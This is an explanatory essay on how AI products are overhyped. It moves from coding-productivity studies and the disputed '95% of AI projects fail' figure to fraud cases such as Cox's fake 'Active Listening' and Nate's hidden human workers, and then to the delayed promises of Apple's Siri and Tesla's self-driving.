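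The gain shrinks because the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12. If AI lets it write 30, the team still releases only 12, a gain of 20%, and 18 unreviewed changes pile up every week. If the team then speeds up reviewing, how many new features its customers want may become the limit.

Real teams can adjust, for example by moving people from writing to reviewing. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when nothing can make up for a shortage. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which is low. A simplified version of their model, with two equally important inputs, gives

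*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the code written and *H* is the later human work. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. All three quantities start at 1.

| Code written (*A*) | Later work (*H*) | Finished output (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

A seller could truthfully advertise that a tool produces 2.8 times as much code, while the buyer gets 24% more finished software. Even a tool that wrote code perfectly would raise that gain only to 26%. A disappointing product can catch up quickly, as the last row shows. Once AI also doubles the capacity for reviewing and testing, output more than doubles, even if the AI gets no better at writing code.

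The equal weights are an assumption, and releases are an imperfect measure of output, since a release today may contain more than a release did in 2022. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The company in He and colleagues' paper got its extra code merged by automating much of the review, which shows that the limit can move.

### The claim that 95% of company AI projects fail

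In August 2025, many people heard that AI was failing at almost every company that tried it. The claim came from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which stated that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. NANDA is a project to build software that connects AI agents to one another.

The 95% figure covered only custom tools for specific tasks. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The remaining 95% included the 80% that had never run a pilot. Of those that had run one, 25% succeeded in putting a tool into production.

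A tool counted as a success only if users or executives reported "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (profit and loss). One that only broke even would not qualify. General chatbots such as ChatGPT didn't count towards the 5% either, though staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. MIT NANDA reasoned that these tools mainly improved individual productivity, but a company whose staff work faster may be getting more than "zero return".

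MIT NANDA sampled 52 organisations and admitted that they might not represent the wider market. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast for 80,000 Hours, infers that the 5% comes from those interviews and so describes two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The corrected figure is no more certain, because only about ten of the 52 would have run pilots, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

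Wiblin also traced how the number spread. *Fortune* reported in a headline that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing, although the figure was a share of organisations, not pilots. It also said the research included 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, when the actual numbers were 52 and 153. *Forbes*, Axios and *Harvard Business Review* repeated the finding, which contributed to a fall in technology shares. Few readers could check it. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that NANDA kept the report behind a "cryptic form". Most people knew it only as "the MIT study", which made it sound like reviewed academic work.

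MIT NANDA blamed the failures on tools that don't learn or remember, and listed its own technology among the remedies. According to Wiblin, all four authors worked on AI agents and the document disclosed no conflict of interest. The document was also hype, although it exaggerated failure. No public evidence shows that its authors disbelieved it.

Wiblin's correction also goes too far. He says that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", but an application could also count as a success if someone had merely remarked on a productivity gain.

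Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, points out that ten weeks later a more optimistic report from Wharton went viral for finding that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. A more useful question is whether projects achieve what their buyers expected. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that one in four AI initiatives was achieving the expected return on growth. It also found that 31% of the use cases it studied were in full production, double the share a year earlier. ISG advises companies on technology, so it benefits from showing that they need help, and a missed target may only mean that the target was unrealistic.

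### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have also often underestimated what AI would be able to do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed a forecasting tournament held in 2022. Language models went on to score much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most.

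Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared median forecasts with the best scores that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low.

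In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The public and superforecasters had greatly underestimated its pace, while AI experts and Todd himself had somewhat underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18. That is a good forecasting record, but a customer who bought a product because of a six-month promise could have to wait an extra year.

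Some forecasts from outside the companies also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of very rapid AI development. They first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later revised that estimate to about 75%.

A prediction can also miss its deadline and then start to come true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as missed. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied were labeled "created by AI". One enthusiastic firm doesn't represent the whole industry, and the forecast still missed its date, but people who had called it absurd were also wrong. The view that language models could only look up known mathematics also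 proved wrong when AI solved Erdős problems with no previously known solution.

### Which products people remember

A transcription tool that does slightly less than advertised won't make the news. Most people therefore judge AI by its worst failures and most surprising successes. *Littlewood’s Law and the Global Media* argues that this distortion grows as the world's population and media grow, because there are more extreme cases to report.

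Suppose that of 1,000 AI products, 40 fail embarrassingly, 20 amaze everyone and 940 fall a little short. If reporters cover all 60 extreme cases and 1% of the rest, they produce about 69 stories. About 58% of those stories describe embarrassing failures, although only 4% of the products failed that way. Readers who follow sceptics will mostly see the 40 failures, while those who follow enthusiasts will mostly see the 20 successes, so the two groups can be sincerely convinced of opposite conclusions.

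AI Forecast Ledger is skewed by design, since it records the "loudest" public predictions, which are often extreme and therefore more likely to fail. It had also settled only five predictions by September 2026, a very small sample. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included a prediction that radiologists would become obsolete. A list of the Erdős problems that AI has solved is skewed toward success unless it also counts failed attempts.

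Researchers can reduce the distortion by choosing cases before they know the results, as Becker and colleagues did when they had programmers describe each task before the coin flip. But people also choose whether to take part. METR's second experiment lost some of the programmers who relied most on AI, which probably lowered its estimate, while He and colleagues studied a company unusually likely to benefit. None of these studies followed a random sample of AI products from launch, which a general answer would require.

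### The size and direction of the gap

People have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will help in daily work. In one 2025 study, experts predicted that AI would cut programmers' working time by well over a third, but the programmers took longer with it. The median forecasts of AI's benchmark scores that year were about right or too low. People probably assumed that high test scores meant AI would save time, and overlooked how much of a job the tests don't cover.

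AI products do seem to deliver less than promoters claim when the claim is about finished work, but no single percentage describes the gap. METR's first trial found a loss where a benefit was expected. By 2026 the better-supported figures in programming were a gain of about 1.5 times in pull requests at a company with favourable conditions and 30% more releases among GitHub developers. These are large gains for any workplace tool, though smaller than the doubling some promoters promise. Other occupations may see smaller gains, since Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI.

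The programming studies also compare results with what users, experts or managers expected, not with what sellers advertised. They measure *E* − *D* at best, so they can't show how much of the disappointment the sellers caused. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' study may have based their 24% expectation on an advertisement, a colleague's opinion or a good experience with the tool.

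## Hype made by people who know the claim is false

The AI coding tools in these studies did at least part of what people expected of them. Other sellers charge for an ability that the product doesn't have at all. Manufactured hype of this kind tends to follow four steps:

1. The seller picks an ability that buyers already believe in or fear, because such a claim needs little proof.
2. The seller claims the ability in the present tense. "Our system will soon read contracts" invites the buyer to ask when, while "our system reads contracts" suggests that other customers already use it.
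3. The seller hides how the service really works, often by calling the method a trade secret.
4. The seller collects the money before the buyer can check the result.

### Active Listening

Many people suspect that their phones listen to their conversations and choose advertisements to match. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The FTC's Active Listening Settlements* says that new acquaintances raise this with its author, a lawyer, more than any other topic. There has never been any proof of it, as MediaPost's *Cox Media Group Claims It Can Target Ads Based On Conversations* pointed out in December 2023. That year Cox Media Group, which owns television and radio stations and runs a local marketing business, told small businesses that the suspicion was correct and offered to sell them the results as "Active Listening".

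The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, later took action against Cox. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox claimed on its website that it could identify buyers from casual conversations in real time. It promised customers a weekly list of people who had talked about needing their product, and urged them to claim an exclusive territory before their competitors did. Cox answered doubts about the technology by writing, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI." It also wrote, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," making a selling point of people's unease.

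Salespeople asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?" Cox also coached its staff to answer sceptics. They were to say that when a microphone picked up a keyword, an AI algorithm added the person speaking to a list, and that voice made up 40% to 50% of the behaviour the service tracked. They could also name Alexa, Google and Samsung as some of its 570 data sources. If a customer asked whether this was legal, they were to say that consumers had "opted in" by accepting the terms of their apps and devices.

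| What Cox told customers | What they received, according to the FTC |
|---|---|
| Voice data from phones, televisions and smart speakers | Email lists bought from data brokers, with no voice data |
| AI that picked out relevant conversations | No such AI |
| Consumers who had agreed to the listening | No consent from anyone |
| Buyers within, for example, 10 miles of the business | People from all over the country, only a fraction of them nearby |

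Cox resold the lists for much more than the data cost. A business might reasonably buy an email list, but not at a price set for data from overheard conversations. The FTC also said that Active Listening would have broken the law if it had worked, because clicking through compulsory terms is not consent to voice recording at home.

A customer would have struggled to detect the deception from sales alone. Suppose a roofer's advertisement normally wins four customers from a bought list and would win eight from a list built from real conversations. By chance, the ordinary list would bring in six or more customers in about 21% of campaigns, and the better list would bring in five or fewer in about 19%, so the roofer couldn't reliably tell them apart after one campaign. Checking the addresses would have worked better, since a roofer in Orlando has no use for homeowners in Oregon.

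404 Media's *Marketing Company Claims That It Actually Is Listening to Your Phone* exposed the pitch in December 2023. On 21 May 2026 the FTC announced settlements totalling $930,000. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two small marketing firms that worked with it, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each. *Cox Media fined for claiming it used AI to track consumer conversations* (Godoy, 2026) called this a fine, but the FTC intends the money to go to Cox's customers.

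The settlements became final on 26 August. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. No court has tested the FTC's account, though Cox has not publicly argued that the service really listened. For the next 20 years, the companies must keep any evidence that contradicts their claims about voice data, consent or location, which will make it harder for them to say they didn't know a claim was false.

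People still believed the false claim after the product was gone, including some who followed the case closely enough to comment on it. During the public comment period, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to add a ban on surveillance products and stricter consent rules to the orders against the two smaller firms. The FTC (2026) replied that no eavesdropping had taken place, so there was no surveillance to forbid.

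### Did Cox know?

In The Desk's *Cox Media to pay $880,000 to settle FTC probe* (2026), a Cox spokesperson said that the local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials, then withdrew them "expeditiously" and stopped using the product.

The FTC's documents partly support this. MindSift supplied the service for Cox to sell under Cox's name. The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* alleges that MindSift also supplied the line "Where do you want us to listen?" and ghost-wrote replies to sceptical customers. One of those replies contained the 40% to 50% figure that Cox taught its staff to repeat. The FTC charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with a second offence for giving Cox the means to deceive its customers. Because MindSift supplied the lists, it was better placed than Cox to know that they involved no voice data.

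When reporters asked Cox about the service in December 2023, it said that its businesses "do not listen to any conversations" and saw only anonymised data from other companies, though it described some of that data as "based on voice". The website came down quickly, but the FTC alleges that Cox kept telling some customers in sales presentations until mid-2024 that its AI analysed conversations. If so, Cox was still making the claim months after denying it to the press, which counts against it.

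Simon Willison, a programmer who has long argued that phones don't eavesdrop for advertisers, proposed a less deliberate origin for the claim. Willison (2024) noticed that the last two of Cox's leaked sales slides described ordinary ad targeting. The advertiser uploaded data on past customers, chose keywords and put a tracking pixel, a tiny invisible image that records visits, on its website. He suggested that "active listening" began as a fancy name for this process, and that the marketing team, not understanding the technology, got carried away by the metaphor and added slides about voice data.

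If he is right, nobody needed to plan the lie. One person writes that the service "listens to the market", and another, who has never seen the software, takes this literally and says it uses a microphone. A third person then has to tell a customer where the microphone is. The company ends up selling a feature that doesn't exist, even though each person may have believed the previous one.

When the FTC announced the settlements, Willison (2026) wrote that they appeared to confirm his theory. They confirm his prediction that the technology didn't exist, which was the more important part, but they don't show how the claim began. He also imagined Cox's team inventing the name, which fits poorly with the FTC's statement that MindSift was offering Active Listening both directly to small businesses and through Cox. The metaphor could have escalated at MindSift instead, but it had become a literal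 claim by the time somebody there wrote "Yes, your devices are listening to you".

Even if Cox began selling the product in good faith, that wouldn't excuse the later sales. Cox's staff told customers that they could hear private conversations, and asking to see some of the voice data would have exposed the problem. The public record doesn't show whether anyone at Cox asked. If nobody did, Cox was indifferent to whether an extraordinary claim was true, which is enough to make the hype manufactured.

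### People doing the work credited to AI

A seller can also deliver the promised result and lie about what produced it. Nate, a startup founded in 2018, offered an app that would complete a purchase on any shopping website with one tap. After a shopper chose, say, a pair of sneakers, Nate's AI would supposedly pick the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order.

US prosecutors charged Nate's founder and former head, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. He pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that he told investors Nate could complete purchases "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. It alleges that the AI actually completed "effectively zero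 percent" of purchases, and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made them by hand.

Nate's founder, Saniger, had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Prosecutors say that instead of telling investors the system wasn't ready, Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, calling the figures a trade secret.

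If true, this is much stronger evidence of knowledge than anything public about Cox. Someone who has never measured a product's performance may honestly overrate it, but it's hard to see why anyone would hide a dashboard without knowing what it showed. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* also reports the indictment's allegation that, when orders piled up after a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Saniger had investors' purchases handled first so that they wouldn't become suspicious.

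Shoppers may have received what they ordered, so the loss fell mainly on investors. Suppose a contractor earns $5 an hour and makes ten purchases in that time, so each purchase costs 50 cents in labour, while working software would make it for one cent. Ten million purchases would cost $5 million by hand and $100,000 by software. Investors who believed in the software would expect costs to stay low as the company grew, but every extra order needed more labour. Saniger raised more than $40 million, and according to the indictment, investors lost nearly all their money when the company failed in 2023. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, brought a civil case over the same conduct and put the amount raised at over $42 million, according to The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing Related Securities Fraud* (2025).

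Using people to support an AI system isn't deceptive in itself. A company might honestly say that software handles 90% of orders and staff handle the rest. Saniger's remark about unusual cases described this kind of arrangement. It made a good cover story because an investor who saw a human worker would already have an explanation, and only the automation rate could have disproved it.

### What really happened at Builder.ai

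The best-known story of hidden human labour, about Builder.ai, is mostly wrong. The London company, which built apps for customers, raised more than $500 million from investors including Microsoft and collapsed in 2025. News outlets then reported that its AI assistant, Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India, as in Xataka On's *Builder.ai Promised to Revolutionize Programming With AI*.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* checked the story with former Builder.ai engineers, a week after the publication had repeated the claim itself. The engineers said a team of about 15 had built a working code generator on top of the GPT and Claude language models. Builder.ai also used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced programmers in several countries, including India, to build apps for customers, which is probably where the number 700 came from. The *Financial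 Times* traced the viral version to a social media post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record as a reporter.

The newsletter also explains why the alleged trick would have made little sense in 2024. Users expected code almost at once, but a person would need 10 to 30 minutes to write it. Programmers under pressure to answer faster would have turned to a language model, so the company might as well have connected customers to the model directly.

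The former engineers have an interest in this version, because they feared the viral story would damage their careers. But their account is specific, and it matches what Builder.ai told customers about human involvement. In 2021 the company advertised that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would build each app.

Even with the correction, Builder.ai may well have exaggerated its AI in its early marketing. According to Xataka On, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the startup's "human-assisted AI" in 2019. Language models that could write useful code didn't exist then, and Xataka On says the startup really had humans with some limited AI tools. Testimony about a code generator launched in December 2023 doesn't show whether the early marketing was accurate.

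Separately, people familiar with Builder.ai's accounts told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million. Lenders seized its remaining cash, and it went bankrupt. The company and its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had previously denied any misreporting, according to NeuronFeed's *Builder.ai founder Sachin Dev Duggal named in Indian money laundering complaint*.

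Bloomberg Government's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) describes an American criminal investigation that has sought records about the company's financial reporting. *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* (Crosby, 2026) reports an allegation in the Indian complaint that the founder benefited from millions taken from a defunct electronics manufacturer. Neither case concerns people pretending to be software, so neither confirms the viral story.

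### An accuracy figure and a promise of income

Workado, an American software company, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Tossing a coin would score about 50%. If the tool were 53% accurate and its errors fell equally on human and AI-written text, an editor who checked 100 human-written articles could expect it to label about 47 of them as AI-written, compared with two at the advertised accuracy.

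According to the FTC, Workado's model was developed to classify academic writing, but the company sold it for all kinds of text. Someone may have carelessly applied a good score on essays to everything, rather than deliberately inventing the figure. Workado settled, and the case did not establish what its managers believed. But a company that publishes a figure as exact as 98% without a suitable test is at best indifferent to whether it's true.

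Promises of income are harder to check because they depend on the buyer's later business as well as the product. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that held phone conversations, along with business coaching and the right to resell the software. It alleged that the company made deceptive promises about earnings and refunds, and that some small businesses lost up to $250,000.

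A scheme like this can advertise with true stories. Suppose 100 people each pay $20,000 for the right to resell a product. Two of them earn $100,000 each and the rest earn nothing. The seller can show genuine interviews with the two winners, although the average buyer earns $2,000, a net loss of $18,000. The other 98 will ask the seller for refunds. The seller might sincerely believe the promise at first, but one who keeps making it after dozens of these requests knows that most buyers lose money.

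### What counts of legal cases can show

The number of "AI fraud" cases is an unreliable measure of how common manufactured hype is, because it depends heavily on what one counts. Two further prosecutions involve AI companies but allege offences that a company in any industry could commit. The Justice Department's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged* concerns a founder accused of misleading investors about revenue. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes an indictment, unsealed in April 2026, that alleges conventional accounting and securities fraud.

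| Company or product | Legal cases | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Active Listening | 3 | The product lacked the advertised ability |
| Nate | 2 | People did the work credited to AI |
| Workado | 1 | The accuracy figure lacked support |
| Air AI | 1 | The company made false promises of earnings and refunds |
| SKAEL | 1 | The founder misstated revenue |
| Company in the April 2026 indictment | 1 | Executives misstated the company's finances |

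The table covers nine legal cases involving six companies or products. Only four of the six involve false claims about what an AI product could do or earn. Builder.ai, the most famous example, is not included in these totals because the American investigation into it has not led to any publicly reported charge over its AI.

The FTC's announcements need the same care. In September 2024 it launched Operation AI Comply with five actions. Three were against schemes that promised income from online shops. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The fifth was against Rytr, which the FTC accused of offering a writing tool that helped people produce fake customer reviews, not of exaggerating what the tool could do. In December 2025 the agency took what DLA Piper (2026) calls the rare step of reopening the Rytr settlement, and cancelled it. The operation can therefore count as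 five actions, four that still stand, or one that was mainly about an AI product's abilities.

Even a carefully defined count can't give a rate without an estimate of how many schemes go undetected. Ten cases a year would mean about 50 schemes if regulators catch one in five, and about 1,000 if they catch one in 100. Small businesses that lose a few hundred dollars on a useless service may never complain, and some never learn that it was useless. The cases that reach the authorities probably involve unusually large losses or unusually clear evidence, such as Nate's dashboard.

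The number of cases also depends on the regulators. When the FTC approved the final Cox orders, only two of its five commissioner seats were filled. Cases can rise because more companies are lying or because more officials are investigating. Agencies may also have started describing old kinds of fraud as AI cases because the subject attracts attention.

Case counts also lag behind the market. Cox began selling Active Listening in 2023, but the final order against it came in August 2026, 32 months after reporters exposed the pitch. The number of cases in 2026 is therefore partly a measure of what companies said three years earlier, about products that many of them no longer sell, and not just of how honestly they are selling AI in 2026.

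## Real products promised too much or too early

Unlike Cox Media Group, which had no AI that listened to conversations, Apple had at least part of a better Siri when it advertised one. Tesla's cars could already steer and brake on their own on some roads when Elon Musk began predicting that they would soon need no driver. Developers of real products can believe their own promises and still mislead customers, because they underestimate how much work is left.

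### Why schedules slip

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 48.6 days.

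Someone making such a forecast usually pictures the steps ahead and adds up the time for each, which leaves out unforeseen delays such as an illness or a lost file. Past projects include those delays, so they are a better guide. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as forecast, so next year's students could multiply their own estimates by 1.6. But a team building a new kind of AI product has few past projects to learn from.

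Products with many parts run late even when each part has a sensible schedule. If five teams each have an 80% chance of finishing by spring, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five finish is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each team can truthfully tell its manager that it will probably finish on time, even though the product will probably be late.

### From a prototype to a product

A prototype usually handles the common cases, and the rare ones then take most of the work. For example, an assistant might receive ten common kinds of request, each making up 8% of the total, and 1,000 rare kinds that share the other 20%. If its developers get one kind working each week, starting with the common ones, it handles 80% of requests after ten weeks. Anyone extrapolating from that pace would expect 95% within another two weeks, but each rare kind adds only 0.02 percentage points, so getting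 from 80% to 95% would take 750 weeks.

A better model can fix hundreds of kinds of problem at once, so AI developers don't have to work through the list one kind at a time. Progress comes in jumps, which helps the product but makes its completion date even harder to predict. A team may need only one more good idea to finish, or it may find that its whole design can't reach the required standard.

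### Fixed dates, lost warnings and silence

Companies often choose the date of an announcement before they know what they will be able to announce. Apple previews its software every June and sells new iPhones every September. A feature left out of the September advertisements misses the main selling season, so managers are tempted to include it based on a forecast that it will be ready. Rivals add to the pressure. OpenAI and Google both demonstrated new talking assistants about four weeks before Apple's June 2024 event.

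Warnings also get lost between engineers and marketing, much as they do between a laboratory and the press. An engineer may report that an assistant handles 80% of test requests and should be ready by April if the new model works, but a 30-second advertisement has room for only one request and one correct answer.

Managers who learn of a delay have reasons to keep quiet. The team might still catch up, and an announcement would hurt sales immediately. But if a company sells 100,000 devices a month and waits three months to admit a delay, it will have sold 300,000 devices to people it could have warned. Even if the original promise was an honest mistake, the company chose not to tell those buyers about the delay.

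### Apple's Siri

In June 2024, Apple previewed a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on the user's own messages and calendar ("personal context"), understand what was on the screen, and carry out actions across several apps. Apple then promoted the new Siri in advertisements for the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. In one, the actor Bella Ramsey runs into an acquaintance, asks Siri for the name of the man from a meeting at a certain café, and gets the answer at once.

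In March 2025 Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and withdrew the advertisements. By then the advertisements had been running for several months, as MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* points out.

The National Advertising Division, the industry body that also reviewed Microsoft's Copilot claims, published its decision on 22 April. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of a web page, above descriptions of many AI features. Readers could reasonably conclude that all of them came with the new iPhone, but Apple released several, including its image generator, in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The division found that the claims lacked support when Apple first made them, and that the footnotes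 were neither clear enough nor close enough to the claims.

Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since arrived, but said it would follow the recommendations. Its objection doesn't help people who bought a phone before those features came out. The division never ruled on the claims about the new Siri, because Apple had already changed them and permanently dropped its "More Personal Siri" video.

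### How much of the new Siri existed

Accounts of the 2024 prototype differ. The Information reported in April 2025 that the June 2024 demonstration had surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen working versions of the features. The only feature from the demonstration switched on in their test devices was a coloured ribbon around the edge of the screen. In interviews in June 2025, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the demonstration was a mock-up. They said that Apple had filmed real software but couldn't make it reliable enough to release.

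Both accounts could be true, since one group may have built a version that worked well enough to film while colleagues never saw it. Bloomberg reported that a senior manager, Robby Walker, told the Siri team in March 2025 that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. At 80%, someone who made five requests a day would see one fail each day on average. Walker reportedly also said the marketing department had wanted to promote the features.

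Apple's later explanation suggests that the prototype was further from a finished product than it looked. *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) quotes Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, as saying that Apple tore it "to the ground" and rebuilt it. If so, more months of polishing would not have made the version in the film ready to release.

The June preview is easy to explain as optimism, since Apple was talking about the future and had some software to base its hopes on. The autumn advertisements are harder to excuse because they showed a customer using the feature when the phones on sale didn't have it. Nobody outside Apple has shown when its managers learned that the spring date was unrealistic. Knowing when they did would make it much easier to judge how honest the last few months of advertising were.

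### The settlement and the Siri that shipped

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in March 2025. According to Miller's summary of the complaint in *Apple Siri settlement* (2026), he alleged that Apple had promoted abilities that didn't exist and wouldn't for years. The parties agreed to settle for $250 million in December 2025, and the terms became public in May 2026. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had introduced dozens of other AI features since 2024, and that the claims concerned the availability of "two additional features".

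*What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the court gave preliminary approval in July and will hold the final hearing on 24 February 2027. Miller's July headline said the settlement "just got approved", omitting another qualification, that the approval was preliminary. Buyers in the United States can claim for an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model bought between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025.

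Each claim starts at $25 per phone and can rise to $95 if few people file. The buyers' lawyers say that claimants will probably get at least $61.06, their experts' estimate of how much each customer overpaid. Payments can cover that overpayment only if most customers don't file. The newsletter TidBITS, which Lake cites, put the number of eligible phones at roughly 37 million. At $61.06 each, the overpayment would come to about $2.26 billion, nine times the whole settlement. The experts worked for the buyers and may have estimated high, but even a third of their figure would be three times what Apple is paying.

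Apple (2026) announced the replacement, called Siri AI, in June, and this time promised only a beta (an unfinished public version) later in the year. It kept that promise, releasing the beta on 14 September with personal context, onscreen awareness and app actions, the three abilities from 2024, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026). It worked only in English at first, according to Gizmodo, and Apple added more languages in October.

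Reviewers of the test versions disagreed about how good the new Siri was. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, was delighted after a month, while Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called it "practical but plain". Neither reviewer measured how often it failed, so it isn't clear how far it has improved on Walker's 80%.

Many European customers are still waiting for Siri AI. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said it couldn't release the product on iPhones and iPads in the European Union with iOS 27. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a law that makes the largest technology companies open their platforms to competitors, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals, though this is only Apple's side of the dispute.

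### Tesla's dates

Apple missed one date badly. Tesla has been missing dates for full self-driving for about a decade. These are some of the best-known forecasts, the first four of them Musk's own:

| Date of forecast | What Tesla would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Show a car driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such demonstration |
| April 2019 | Have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in service |
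| January 2022 | Make self-driving safer than a human driver that year | The system still needed an attentive driver |
| October 2024 | Start unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California in 2025 | Customers still had to supervise |
| October 2026 | Start unsupervised driving in customers' cars between April and June 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla's latest promise is also narrower than its earlier ones. Owners would add their cars to a taxi fleet that Tesla manages, and the cars would drive themselves only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Buyers had expected a car that could take them anywhere while they slept.

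Tesla has delivered a real robotaxi service, which by October 2026 ran in six American metropolitan areas. Each car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver, but Tesla was operating cars without supervision in the other five areas. Most of the service zones covered small parts of their cities, and the cars mostly kept to slow routes and off highways, so they avoided many of the rare, difficult situations that a finished product must handle. This is a sensible way to start a taxi service, but it falls far short of what Tesla had been selling since 2016.

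### What regulators and courts decided

From May 2021, Tesla advertised features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that it had adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and unlawful, because the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't.

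According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The delay doesn't make the names accurate, though Tesla may have been right to complain about it. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. Tesla avoided any suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

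Tesla changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

Investors who sued over Musk's statements from 2019 to 2023 lost. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they had not adequately alleged that Musk did not believe his own timelines. At least four of the eight disputed timeline statements were clearly opinions, and Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology might take longer. The court was deciding whether the complaint was strong enough to continue, so it did not find that Musk was sincere.

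No court has yet ruled on the merits of the car buyers' case against Tesla. The buyers object mainly to a statement on Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024 that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving (Insurance Journal, 2025). In August 2025, a judge allowed groups of buyers to sue together, partly because Tesla had failed to demonstrate a long autonomous drive with any of its cars.

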